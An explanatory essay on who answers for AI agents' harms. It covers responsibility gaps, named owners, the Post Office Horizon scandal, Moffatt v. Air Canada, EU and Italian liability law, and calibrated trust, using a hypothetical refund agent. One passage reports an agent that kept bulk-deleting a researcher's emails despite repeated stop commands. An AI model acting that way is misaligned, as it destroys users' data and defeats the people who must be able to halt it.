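The best reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible because of their role, even if they don't understand each decision. Nobody can say why the agent refused a particular claim, but the people who gave it the task controlled the choice to do so and can explain it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He adds that there might have been no safe alternative. The retailer had one, because it could have kept the returns desk for disputed claims.

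Thompson reached a similar position by starting from the limits of blame for past outcomes. He proposed that organisations name particular people as overseers, who must watch for defects in how the organisation works and correct them or recommend changes. If the same kind of failure happens again, everyone knows whom to ask, even if many people contributed to it. He wanted overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but saw that the two conflict because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends and interests in it. The same conflict applies to the refund agent. The head of customer service understands refunds but may have a bonus that depends on cutting their cost. The risk team is more detached and knows less about customers.

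Kida Chung-Ta Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people authorise a task, the agent acts through many small operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. An approval record "might show forty-seven green lights" without showing where they lead. The further a human decision is from the result, the less it makes sense to say that the person authorised it. This is a good reason not to treat an agent's owner as the author of everything it does, but a weaker reason not to make them explain why they granted such broad permission.

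Customers will sometimes lose out even though everyone took reasonable care. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). A named owner can close the last two even where nobody is culpable. The retailer would still owe the customers their money, regardless of who explains the failure.

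Language can reopen these gaps. In one experiment, researchers gave 1,261 managers identical documents containing errors, but described the author as an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Among managers whose companies already put agents on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label shifted accountability from the manager towards the system and increased requests for further review by 44%. The wording made little difference to other managers. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* describes colleagues who blamed errors on a system called Kevin, and quotes the reply of Wiles, one of the researchers, that "every agent is owned by a person".

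### The Post Office Horizon case

Britain's Post Office showed how badly accountability can go wrong with ordinary software. In 1999 the state-owned company began equipping its branches with Horizon, a till and accounting system built by a subsidiary of Japan's Fujitsu. The self-employed subpostmasters who run most branches entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally required the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

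Some of these shortfalls did not exist. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could record the same internal transfer more than once. Another appeared in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, when a subpostmaster tried to move £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, the subpostmaster pressed Enter several more times, and the system recorded another £8,000 each time. The accounts then showed £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without subpostmasters' knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years.

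The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters for the shortfalls. Many rang its helpline, and some were told that nobody else had the problem. To keep trading, a subpostmaster who could not explain or repay a shortfall often had to declare that the accounts balanced, and the Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, over 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought between 1999 and 2015. In 2010 a jury found Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, guilty of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

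The courts began to undo this only after Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, and 554 others sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's first version was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that cleared hundreds more people.

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The volume dealt mainly with the harm people suffered and their compensation, and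 he left the conduct of individuals for later.

Several arrangements protected the people with power. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same cases, so no outsider tested its account before a trial. At trial, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it, including at Misra's trial, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The prosecutions largely stopped, but Misra and the others did not see that advice until 2020. Ministers treated the complaints as an operational matter for the company.

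Paula Vennells, chief executive of the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and that colleagues had not passed on what they knew. This is the excuse from ignorance, and it is weak under Thompson's test. After installing a new accounting system, the Post Office prosecuted dozens of subpostmasters each year. An executive did not need to understand the code to ask whether so many people had really turned to theft.

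Horizon's engineers could find its bugs and kept a log of known errors, so the system was not opaque in the way a language model is. An explainable system would not have protected the subpostmasters, because this information never reached anyone who had to act on it and answer for it.

### A working model

British financial regulation offers a way to block that excuse. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, for banks in 2016 and for most other financial firms in 2019. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that no important activity is left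 without a manager in charge of it. Firms must certify each year that other staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules cover almost all staff.

To punish a senior manager for a failure in their area, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

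The case of TSB, a British bank, comes closest to the problem of opaque AI. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised this supplier and got good enough evidence that it was ready.

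The fine came five years after the event, and regulators have rarely punished senior managers under the regime. Some of the care managers take may consist of producing documents to show later. But the regime settles in advance the question that divided Wharton's respondents, and it does so without a special post for AI. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority pointed out that existing senior roles already included responsibility for technology. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, a quarter of the expert panel took a similar view of management in general, and warned that treating AI as exceptional distracts from holding people accountable. Most of the panel, 69%, thought agents need new management approaches.

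### What the refund agent's owner needs

The regime does not cover the retailer, but the retailer can copy it. The head of customer service is probably the best owner for the refund agent, because they control the refund process and can change it. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". The other candidates in the Wharton survey still answer for their own work. The employee answers for the policy edit, the risk team answers for approving the launch, and the vendor answers to the retailer under its contract.

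The owner needs to receive information before they suspect a problem. For the refund agent, that means the refusal rate for each type of claim, the complaints, and a warning before anyone changes the policy, the instructions or the model. The January owner had none of this on Saturday. The owner also needs to know the reasons for the rules, and Shabad warns that this knowledge leaves with experienced staff. Banks must take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they need to do the job. The retailer could require the same handover when the head of customer service leaves, and have someone from the old returns desk explain which claims used to cause arguments.

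Information helps an owner only if they have time to read it. The owner of the refund agent could spend an hour each morning on the figures and a few disputed claims. The number of agents one person owns matters too. Observer suggests that a person can read the output of five agents, must sample the output of 30, and has only the logs for 300. A company that gives one director 60 agents has probably named someone to blame who can do little to oversee them.

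The refund agent's owner must also be able to change or suspend it without first persuading the finance director, and a deputy needs the same power at weekends. The retailer needs a plan for the claims that pile up while the agent is stopped, such as paying small ones automatically and holding the rest for clerks. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began to delete her emails in bulk and kept going despite repeated commands to stop, until she shut down the process by hand. The owner should therefore have a switch that cuts off the agent's access to payments and messages, and should test it before Christmas.

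Finally, an owner who neglects these duties has to face a penalty, such as a smaller bonus, a formal warning or dismissal. The penalty should depend on what the owner did with the information and authority they had. Nearly a quarter of the IT executives in Workato's survey thought they would lose their job over a serious public incident, and more than a third thought their organisation would try to settle one quietly. An owner who expects dismissal for any failure has a strong reason to hide the small ones. If the finance director refused the owner's request for weekend cover, the finance director should have to explain why, so the retailer should keep a written record of the request and the answer.

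## Who is legally liable when an AI decision causes harm?

When an employee makes a mistake at work, the person harmed usually claims against the employer. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so a claimant has to choose among the companies behind it. The company that deployed the agent is the obvious choice because it dealt with the claimant and is easy to find.

Some claims against the deployer are simple, because in English law a business that breaks a contract owes compensation even if it took every care. If the retailer promised a 60-day returns window, it owes a refund to everyone whose valid claim the agent refused on day 45, and a court doesn't need to know why the agent refused. Claims outside a contract are harder. A patient whose tumour was missed by a hospital's software may have to show that somebody was careless, and an opaque system gives them little evidence of that.

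### Blaming the machine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied within a week. Air Canada replied that it did not give the discount after travel. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

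In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

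Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and the tribunal's fees.

The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, but Rivers did not need to know, because anyone could check the chatbot's answer against the policy page. The airline lost its contract defence because it did not produce the terms it relied on. It also gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted the $380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. When a party fails to produce evidence, a court may assume the evidence would not have helped that party, which lawyers call an adverse inference. A deployer with poor records of its AI system runs the same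 risk.

The case involved a small sum, and the decision does not bind other courts. The decision also rested on negligence, so Air Canada might have done better if it had shown that it tested the chatbot and corrected errors quickly. Rivers did not say what reasonable care over a chatbot would have involved.

California has since ruled out the airline's main argument by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. In the refund case, this would apply to the model developer, the integrator and the retailer.

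The statute removes only one defence. A defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, had warned that AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foresight and blame. A retailer that can no longer blame its AI agent may therefore make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The argument's success will depend on whether the court asks if the particular mix-up over dates was foreseeable or if misread policies in general were.

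### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. To apply that test, a court has to find out which precautions the company took and what they would have achieved, which can be difficult when the AI is opaque.

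Suppose a hospital can pay $6,000 to have an outside specialist test its diagnostic software after an update, and the test lowers the chance that the software causes $1 million of harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $20,000 to $10,000. That reduction is more than the test costs, so the hospital ought to pay for it.

If courts always noticed a missing test, a hospital would buy the $6,000 test because it would otherwise expect to pay $20,000 in damages. But the harm may look like bad luck, and the patient may never learn that a test was available. If courts detect the missing test only one time in five, skipping it costs the hospital $4,000 on average. The hospital saves $2,000, and its patients face twice the risk. Under strict liability, the hospital would buy the test, because it would expect to pay $20,000 without it and $16,000 with it (the $6,000 fee plus $10,000 in damages).

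| Rule | Expected cost to the hospital without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts always detect missing care | $20,000 | $6,000 | Test |
| Negligence, if courts detect it one time in five | $4,000 | $6,000 | No test |
| Strict liability | $20,000 | $16,000 | Test |

In this example, negligence works only if courts detect missing care more than 30% of the time. Strict liability does not require courts to judge care. The hospital weighs the cost of the test against the harm it prevents, using what it knows about its own software, and can do the same for precautions that no judge or claimant would think to ask about. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

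The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and a hospital may buy the test anyway for fear of bad publicity or a regulator. Strict liability also faces serious objections, and the same numbers help in weighing them.

Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the software caused the harm. That may be difficult if the tumour was too small for anyone to see or was already untreatable. If only half of the injured patients can prove causation, the hospital expects to pay $10,000 without the test and $11,000 with it, so skipping the test is once again cheaper. In this example, strict liability gives the hospital a financial reason to run the test only if it pays for more than 60% of the harm. But claimants have to prove causation under a negligence rule too, so this is a better argument for easing the burden of proof than for keeping negligence.

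Some companies, which lawyers call judgment-proof, could not pay for all the harm they cause. A small software firm with $500,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so it treats a $1 million accident as a $500,000 one. Its expected cost is then $10,000 without the test and $11,000 with it, and it skips the test. This problem could be common in AI supply chains, where the integrator may be far smaller than the model developer or the deployer. A law can reduce the problem by letting the victim claim the full amount from any responsible company, and insurance can also help.

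Strict liability may also discourage organisations from using AI that is safer than the people it would replace. Suppose doctors working without the software have a 3% chance of causing the same harm, through carelessness that courts detect one time in five. Their errors would cost the hospital $6,000 on average, while the software and its test would cost $16,000 under strict liability. The hospital would keep the doctors working alone, although they cause three times as much harm.

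This objection is strong for a hospital, because patients receive most of the benefit of better diagnosis while the hospital pays for the errors. It is much weaker for the refund agent, whose savings go to the retailer. If the retailer would abandon the agent rather than pay for all its mistakes, the agent probably wasn't worth having. Under a negligence rule the retailer might never find this out, because a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs.

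### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law by then. Italy did so with a decree of 6 November, according to Innovation Post's industry article *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti* (2026). Products on the market before that date stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release. A provider that replaces the model inside an older system could therefore bring that system under the new rules if the original risk assessment did not cover the change and the change makes the system more dangerous.

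The directive resolves a long-standing dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An AI provider therefore counts as a manufacturer and is liable if its product is defective and injures someone, even if the provider was careful. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

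A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's ability to keep learning after release, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. The manufacturer of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could not avoid liability by arguing that the lift learned its behaviour after release.

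The rules on evidence matter most for opaque systems. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour, and the patient sues the company that made it. She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with the scan and the opinion of a radiologist who can see the tumour in it. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as test results. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. But the company may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in a form that she can easily understand. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.

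The company may disclose all its evidence and still be unable to explain why the software missed the tumour. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that what she alleges is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The preamble gives as one example a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The patient does not have to prove the difficulty or describe the features of the system that cause it. She might be able to show that her allegation is likely if the disclosed tests show that the software misses far more tumours in scans from older machines like the hospital's. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that no treatment could have saved her.

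Some claimants have simpler routes. A court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the preamble, a missing log is such a breach where the law requires one. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a bottle exploding in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions, and the drafters wanted to avoid fully reversing the burden of proof. In the hospital calculation, the presumptions raise the share of harm that the manufacturer has to pay for, which strict liability needs in order to work.

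How far they raise it depends largely on how courts in 27 countries interpret the word "likely". The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. A company can also discover that its model fails on older scans by testing it on some, without understanding why it fails. The defence should therefore fail more often than the opacity of these systems might suggest. Member states can also restrict it.

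The directive deals with insolvent firms mainly by giving victims more parties to sue. If a defective component makes a product dangerous, the victim can claim the whole sum from the maker of the product or the maker of the component, and whoever pays can then try to recover money from the other. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable. No contract can limit what the injured person receives. Member states can choose whether to set up compensation schemes for victims when every liable company is insolvent.

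### What the directive leaves out

Most of the harm that a bank, an employer or a retailer might do with AI falls outside the directive. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used only for work, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim. A customer whose refund the agent refused would get nothing under the directive, and neither would a rejected borrower or job applicant. The executive in Matthias's lift example would have no claim for the missed meeting.

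A deployer that only uses a system is usually not liable under the directive either. It becomes liable if it builds the system for its own use, or if it presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on the product. A retailer that puts its own brand on a bought-in chatbot might count as a manufacturer for this reason. A hospital that substantially modifies its diagnostic software without the manufacturer's involvement, and then uses it, also counts as a manufacturer, but it is not liable for defects in the parts it did not change.

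It is unclear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot. Suppose a customer returns a scorched kettle, and the retailer's AI refund agent refuses the claim and tells her the kettle is safe. The kettle then sets fire to her kitchen. Damage to her home is a type of harm the directive covers, but its preamble excludes information, such as media files and e-books, from what counts as a product. Courts will have to decide whether an AI system's answer is information in that sense or part of how the software behaves. She could also sue the retailer for negligence, as Moffatt sued the airline.

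The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims against deployers. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected. Those who want to revive the rules argue that product liability does not help some people who are harmed, and worry that member states will each write their own rules. Opponents reply that companies already face the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, and that ordinary national law covers the rest.

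Italy has gone ahead alone with Legislative Decree 160/2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the decree has been in force since 30 September 2026 and applies to claims over damage from the use of an AI system, whether or not the parties had a contract. A rejected borrower who sues an Italian bank can therefore use it. The borrower must first present facts that make the claim plausible, including a link between the system's output and the loss. The court can then order the bank to disclose logs, technical and risk management documents, and information about human oversight. If the bank refuses without good reason, the court may treat the borrower's allegations as admitted or draw other conclusions against the bank, depending on the kind of document.

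The court can also order disclosure from a company that is not a party to the case, such as the provider of the system. But if that company refuses, the penalty is only €1,500 to €10,000. A provider that regards its documentation as a valuable secret may choose to pay. The bank would then have to defend itself without evidence that only the provider has, so it has good reason to secure access by contract beforehand.

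The decree presumes causation where the damage stems from a breach of the AI Act, but the defendant can rebut this, and the decree does not introduce strict liability. A certificate of compliance with the AI Act does not by itself protect a company from liability. If an injured person asks whether the company has liability insurance, it must answer within 30 days, and the person can sue the insurer directly up to the policy limit. A new criminal offence applies to professional users who intentionally fail to provide the human oversight that the law requires for a high-risk system, if this puts lives or public safety in danger. The company itself can face fines and a ban on public contracts.

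### The postponed AI Act

Italy's presumption of causation depends on duties in the AI Act, most of which do not apply yet. The Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, and authorities can fine companies that break them, but it does not give victims a general right to compensation. A breach can still help a claimant, as in Italy, and the documents the Act requires are often the ones a claimant would want to see.

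The Act's most demanding requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include systems used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some AI in products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

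These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that should enforce the rules. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
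| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules outside the high-risk category, including transparency rules for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, and a duty on providers of older generative systems to mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
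| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so the postponement changes little for the retailer. Its customers must already be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. A bank's credit-scoring system is on the list, so the bank has another year before the high-risk duties start.

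A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the EU AI Act's duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a credit-scoring system by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks without meeting the new requirements. Systems for public authorities are an exception, as they must comply by 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to release systems early and then leave their design alone. That may be difficult for providers that build on language models, since they tend to replace the underlying model often, though not every replacement will count as a significant change.

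In the meantime, a rejected borrower in Italy can use the disclosure rules but can rarely point to a breach of the high-risk duties. The patient with the missed tumour cannot use a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements to support a presumption that the software was defective, because those requirements apply to AI in medical devices only from August 2028. She can still rely on the medical device rules.

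### Britain, Singapore and the United States

British consumer law treats a business's AI agent much like an employee, but claims for injury are more complicated. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's old product liability rules, and lawyers disagree about whether software supplied without a physical object is a product. Someone injured by such software may therefore have to prove negligence, with all the difficulties of detection in the hospital example. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability, and its consultation covers digital products and AI.

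Singapore has so far relied on guidance. The IMDA's framework for AI agents is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation, so claimants have to use the ordinary law of contract and negligence. If a deployer ignored the framework, a claimant could still cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

In the United States, Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act is still a bill, and most claims depend on state law. A retailer that sells across the country cannot blame its AI agent in a Californian court, because a state statute rules out that defence, but it can try Air Canada's argument in states without a similar statute.

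## How much should an organisation trust what it cannot fully check?

Liability law settles who pays after an AI system causes harm, but an organisation must decide beforehand how far to rely on the system, usually with incomplete evidence. The retailer can open the record of any refund decision, but it cannot study all 10,000 a day or follow the reasoning behind any of them.

### Well-placed trust

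Engineers faced a version of this problem with autopilots and factory controls long before language models existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that often follows. Managers can't order employees to trust the refund agent a certain amount, but they can decide which claims it handles and how much it may pay.

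Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Too little trust means losing the system's benefits, as happened when operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers. The retailer could make both mistakes at once if it let the agent judge blurred photographs because the agent is good with dates, but still paid clerks to recheck every date.

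Lee and See also ask how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and how specific it is to a particular function or moment. A manager who would give the agent the same freedom whether it erred once in 100 claims or once in 10,000 is not distinguishing finely enough. Trusting the agent with unopened goods but not with photographs, and trusting it less on the day after a policy change, would meet both criteria well.

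General suspicion of a system is a poor substitute for being able to check it fully. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the more suspicious group detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting to how a system is performing.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a similar argument about institutions. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she responds to public figures who say they want to rebuild trust by arguing that "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him, but he didn't deserve it. In a lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that opinion polls show whom people trust and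 not who deserves it. If the retailer surveys its staff and finds that 90% trust the refund agent, it still doesn't know whether the agent deserves that trust.

O'Neill also argues that evidence has to be usable by the person who needs it. An accurate technical report doesn't help a customer place her trust well if she can't follow it.

### The system and the company behind it

The retailer depends on both an agent and the companies that supply it, and it can be right to trust one and not the other. The retailer may have good reason to think the model developer is competent and honest, but still not know whether the agent reads the returns policy correctly. Or the agent may pass every check while its integrator replaces the underlying model without telling anyone. According to Lee and See, research on trust between people found no reliable link between trust in institutions generally and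 trust in a specific person.

Lee and See describe three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. For an opaque system, evidence about process is mostly missing. The retailer can collect evidence about performance by checking decisions. It depends on the suppliers for evidence about purpose, because they know what they designed the model to do and which uses they advise against. Trust tends to be more fragile when it rests on one basis than on several, so a retailer that has only a good record to go on should expect its confidence to collapse after the first bad weekend.

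An organisation can also consider evidence about the supplier, such as whether it gives notice before changing the model, reports faults that customers have not noticed, and answers awkward questions with data. Reputation is weaker evidence because, as O'Neill points out, untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a prototype chatbot that estimates how trustworthy a language model is on a task and how much the user trusts it, and steps in when the two diverge. They tested it in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, which is too few to show much about users, but they found a flaw in their design. The prototype started its estimate of the model's trustworthiness from a general benchmark score, when it should have started from evidence about the specific task. A retailer makes the same mistake if it buys a refund agent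 because the underlying model leads a public ranking.

### Four ways to check an answer

How much evidence about performance an organisation can get depends on how errors in the work come to light.

| How errors come to light | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| At once and cheaply | A computer-checked proof, code that passes its tests, a refund decision compared with the order date | The check covers only what somebody specified |
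| Later, by outcome | A loan, a forecast of Christmas sales | The answer comes late, and sometimes for only some of the cases |
| By sample | Whether a photograph shows damage, whether a summary of a complaint is fair | A person has to examine each case, so most go unchecked |
| Hardly at all | Business strategy, a promotion, an exception for a grieving customer | Experts disagree about the right answer |

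A mathematician who receives a computer-checked proof doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it, because a separate program has verified every step. But the mathematician still has to check that it proves the intended statement. Software tests have the same limit, since code can pass them all and still contain a security hole that nobody tested for.

Outcomes can also mislead because an organisation may see only some of them. A bank eventually learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Its records will therefore show which decisions were too generous, but not which were too harsh. To find the harsh ones, the bank would have to lend to some of the people its system recommended rejecting.

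These categories apply to tasks, not to whole systems. The refund agent counts days, judges photographs and sometimes considers whether to make an exception for someone whose husband has just died. It could be 99% accurate overall with perfect arithmetic and poor judgement, and the retailer would not know unless it measured the tasks separately.

### Where models do best

Recent evidence suggests that models are much better at work that is easy to check. The evaluator METR charts the longest tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In November 2026, it added more open-ended work to the chart. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new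 evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that reinforcement learning needs a signal showing whether the model succeeded. A computer can produce that signal millions of times for a mathematics problem or a piece of code, but nobody has an equally reliable signal for good advice.

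Benchmarks can make the difference hard to see, because most of them use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that goals at work often change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, since Naam is comparing different measures of different work, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a buyer.

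None of these comparisons involved refunds, and the scores for open-ended work depend on human judges who may be wrong. Still, if models improve fastest where computers can check the answers, organisations will tend to have the least evidence about the tasks that models do worst. The agent's good record on dates is therefore a poor guide to how it handles photographs. The need to check work may also limit how much of it an organisation can hand over. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do.

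A system is not reliable just because its output is easy to check. The January refusals were date errors that anyone could have found in seconds, but nobody looked until Monday.

### What a clean sample proves

Decisions that depend on judgement, such as assessing a photograph, usually have to be checked by sampling. Suppose the retailer picks 300 of the agent's decisions at random, and an experienced clerk decides each claim again without seeing what the agent decided. All 300 of the agent's decisions turn out to be right.

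If the agent gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, the chance that any one random decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.049, so a clean sample would occur about one time in twenty. A higher error rate would make it even less likely. The retailer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of this limit.

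One per cent of 10,000 is 100, so the sample is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 100 wrong decisions a day, or up to about 36,500 a year. If the agent made 60 mistakes a day, about one sample in six would still contain none.

The calculation assumes that the clerk notices every error. If reviewers spot only half of them, which is possible, the bound doubles to 2%, or 200 wrong decisions a day. Higher standards also become expensive quickly. To show that the agent makes no more than one mistake a day, an error rate of 0.01%, the retailer needs about 30,000 clean checks. At two minutes each, the work looks like this:

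| Clean checks | Error rate is below | Wrong decisions a day, at most | If reviewers spot half of errors | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 200 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 1,000 hours |

If the clerk finds one error among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three errors it is about 2.6%. The retailer must not discard a bad sample and keep drawing until it gets a clean one, because an agent with a 1% error rate has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a clean sample on one attempt but about a 40% chance of producing at least one in ten attempts. Srivastava and Sah ask organisations to set their threshold for confidence before they look at the evidence, which removes some of the temptation to redraw.

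The retailer might accept up to 100 wrong decisions a day on £40 refunds if it corrects them quickly when customers complain. A hospital would not accept that rate for missed tumours, and it would struggle to prove that its own rate was much lower. If it reads 50 scans a day, it needs 600 days to collect 30,000 cases. Organisations with few cases and high stakes usually have to pool their evidence with others or use somebody else's.

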